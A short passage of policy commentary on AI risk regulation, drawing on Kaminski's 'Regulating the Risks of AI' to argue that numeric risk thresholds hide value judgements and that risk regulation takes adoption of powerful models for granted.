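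Replacing the vague word with a number still requires a value judgement. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people. An engineer who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of it, rather than one in a million, accepts 100 expected deaths instead of one on behalf of people who had no say. Elected lawmakers have a better claim to make that choice, although a figure they write into a statute may be hard to update when the evidence changes.

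Kaminski also observes that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to make it safer. Incident reports, tests and short delays all fit that description. A regulator could apply them well to one model after another without anyone deciding whether developers should build more powerful models.
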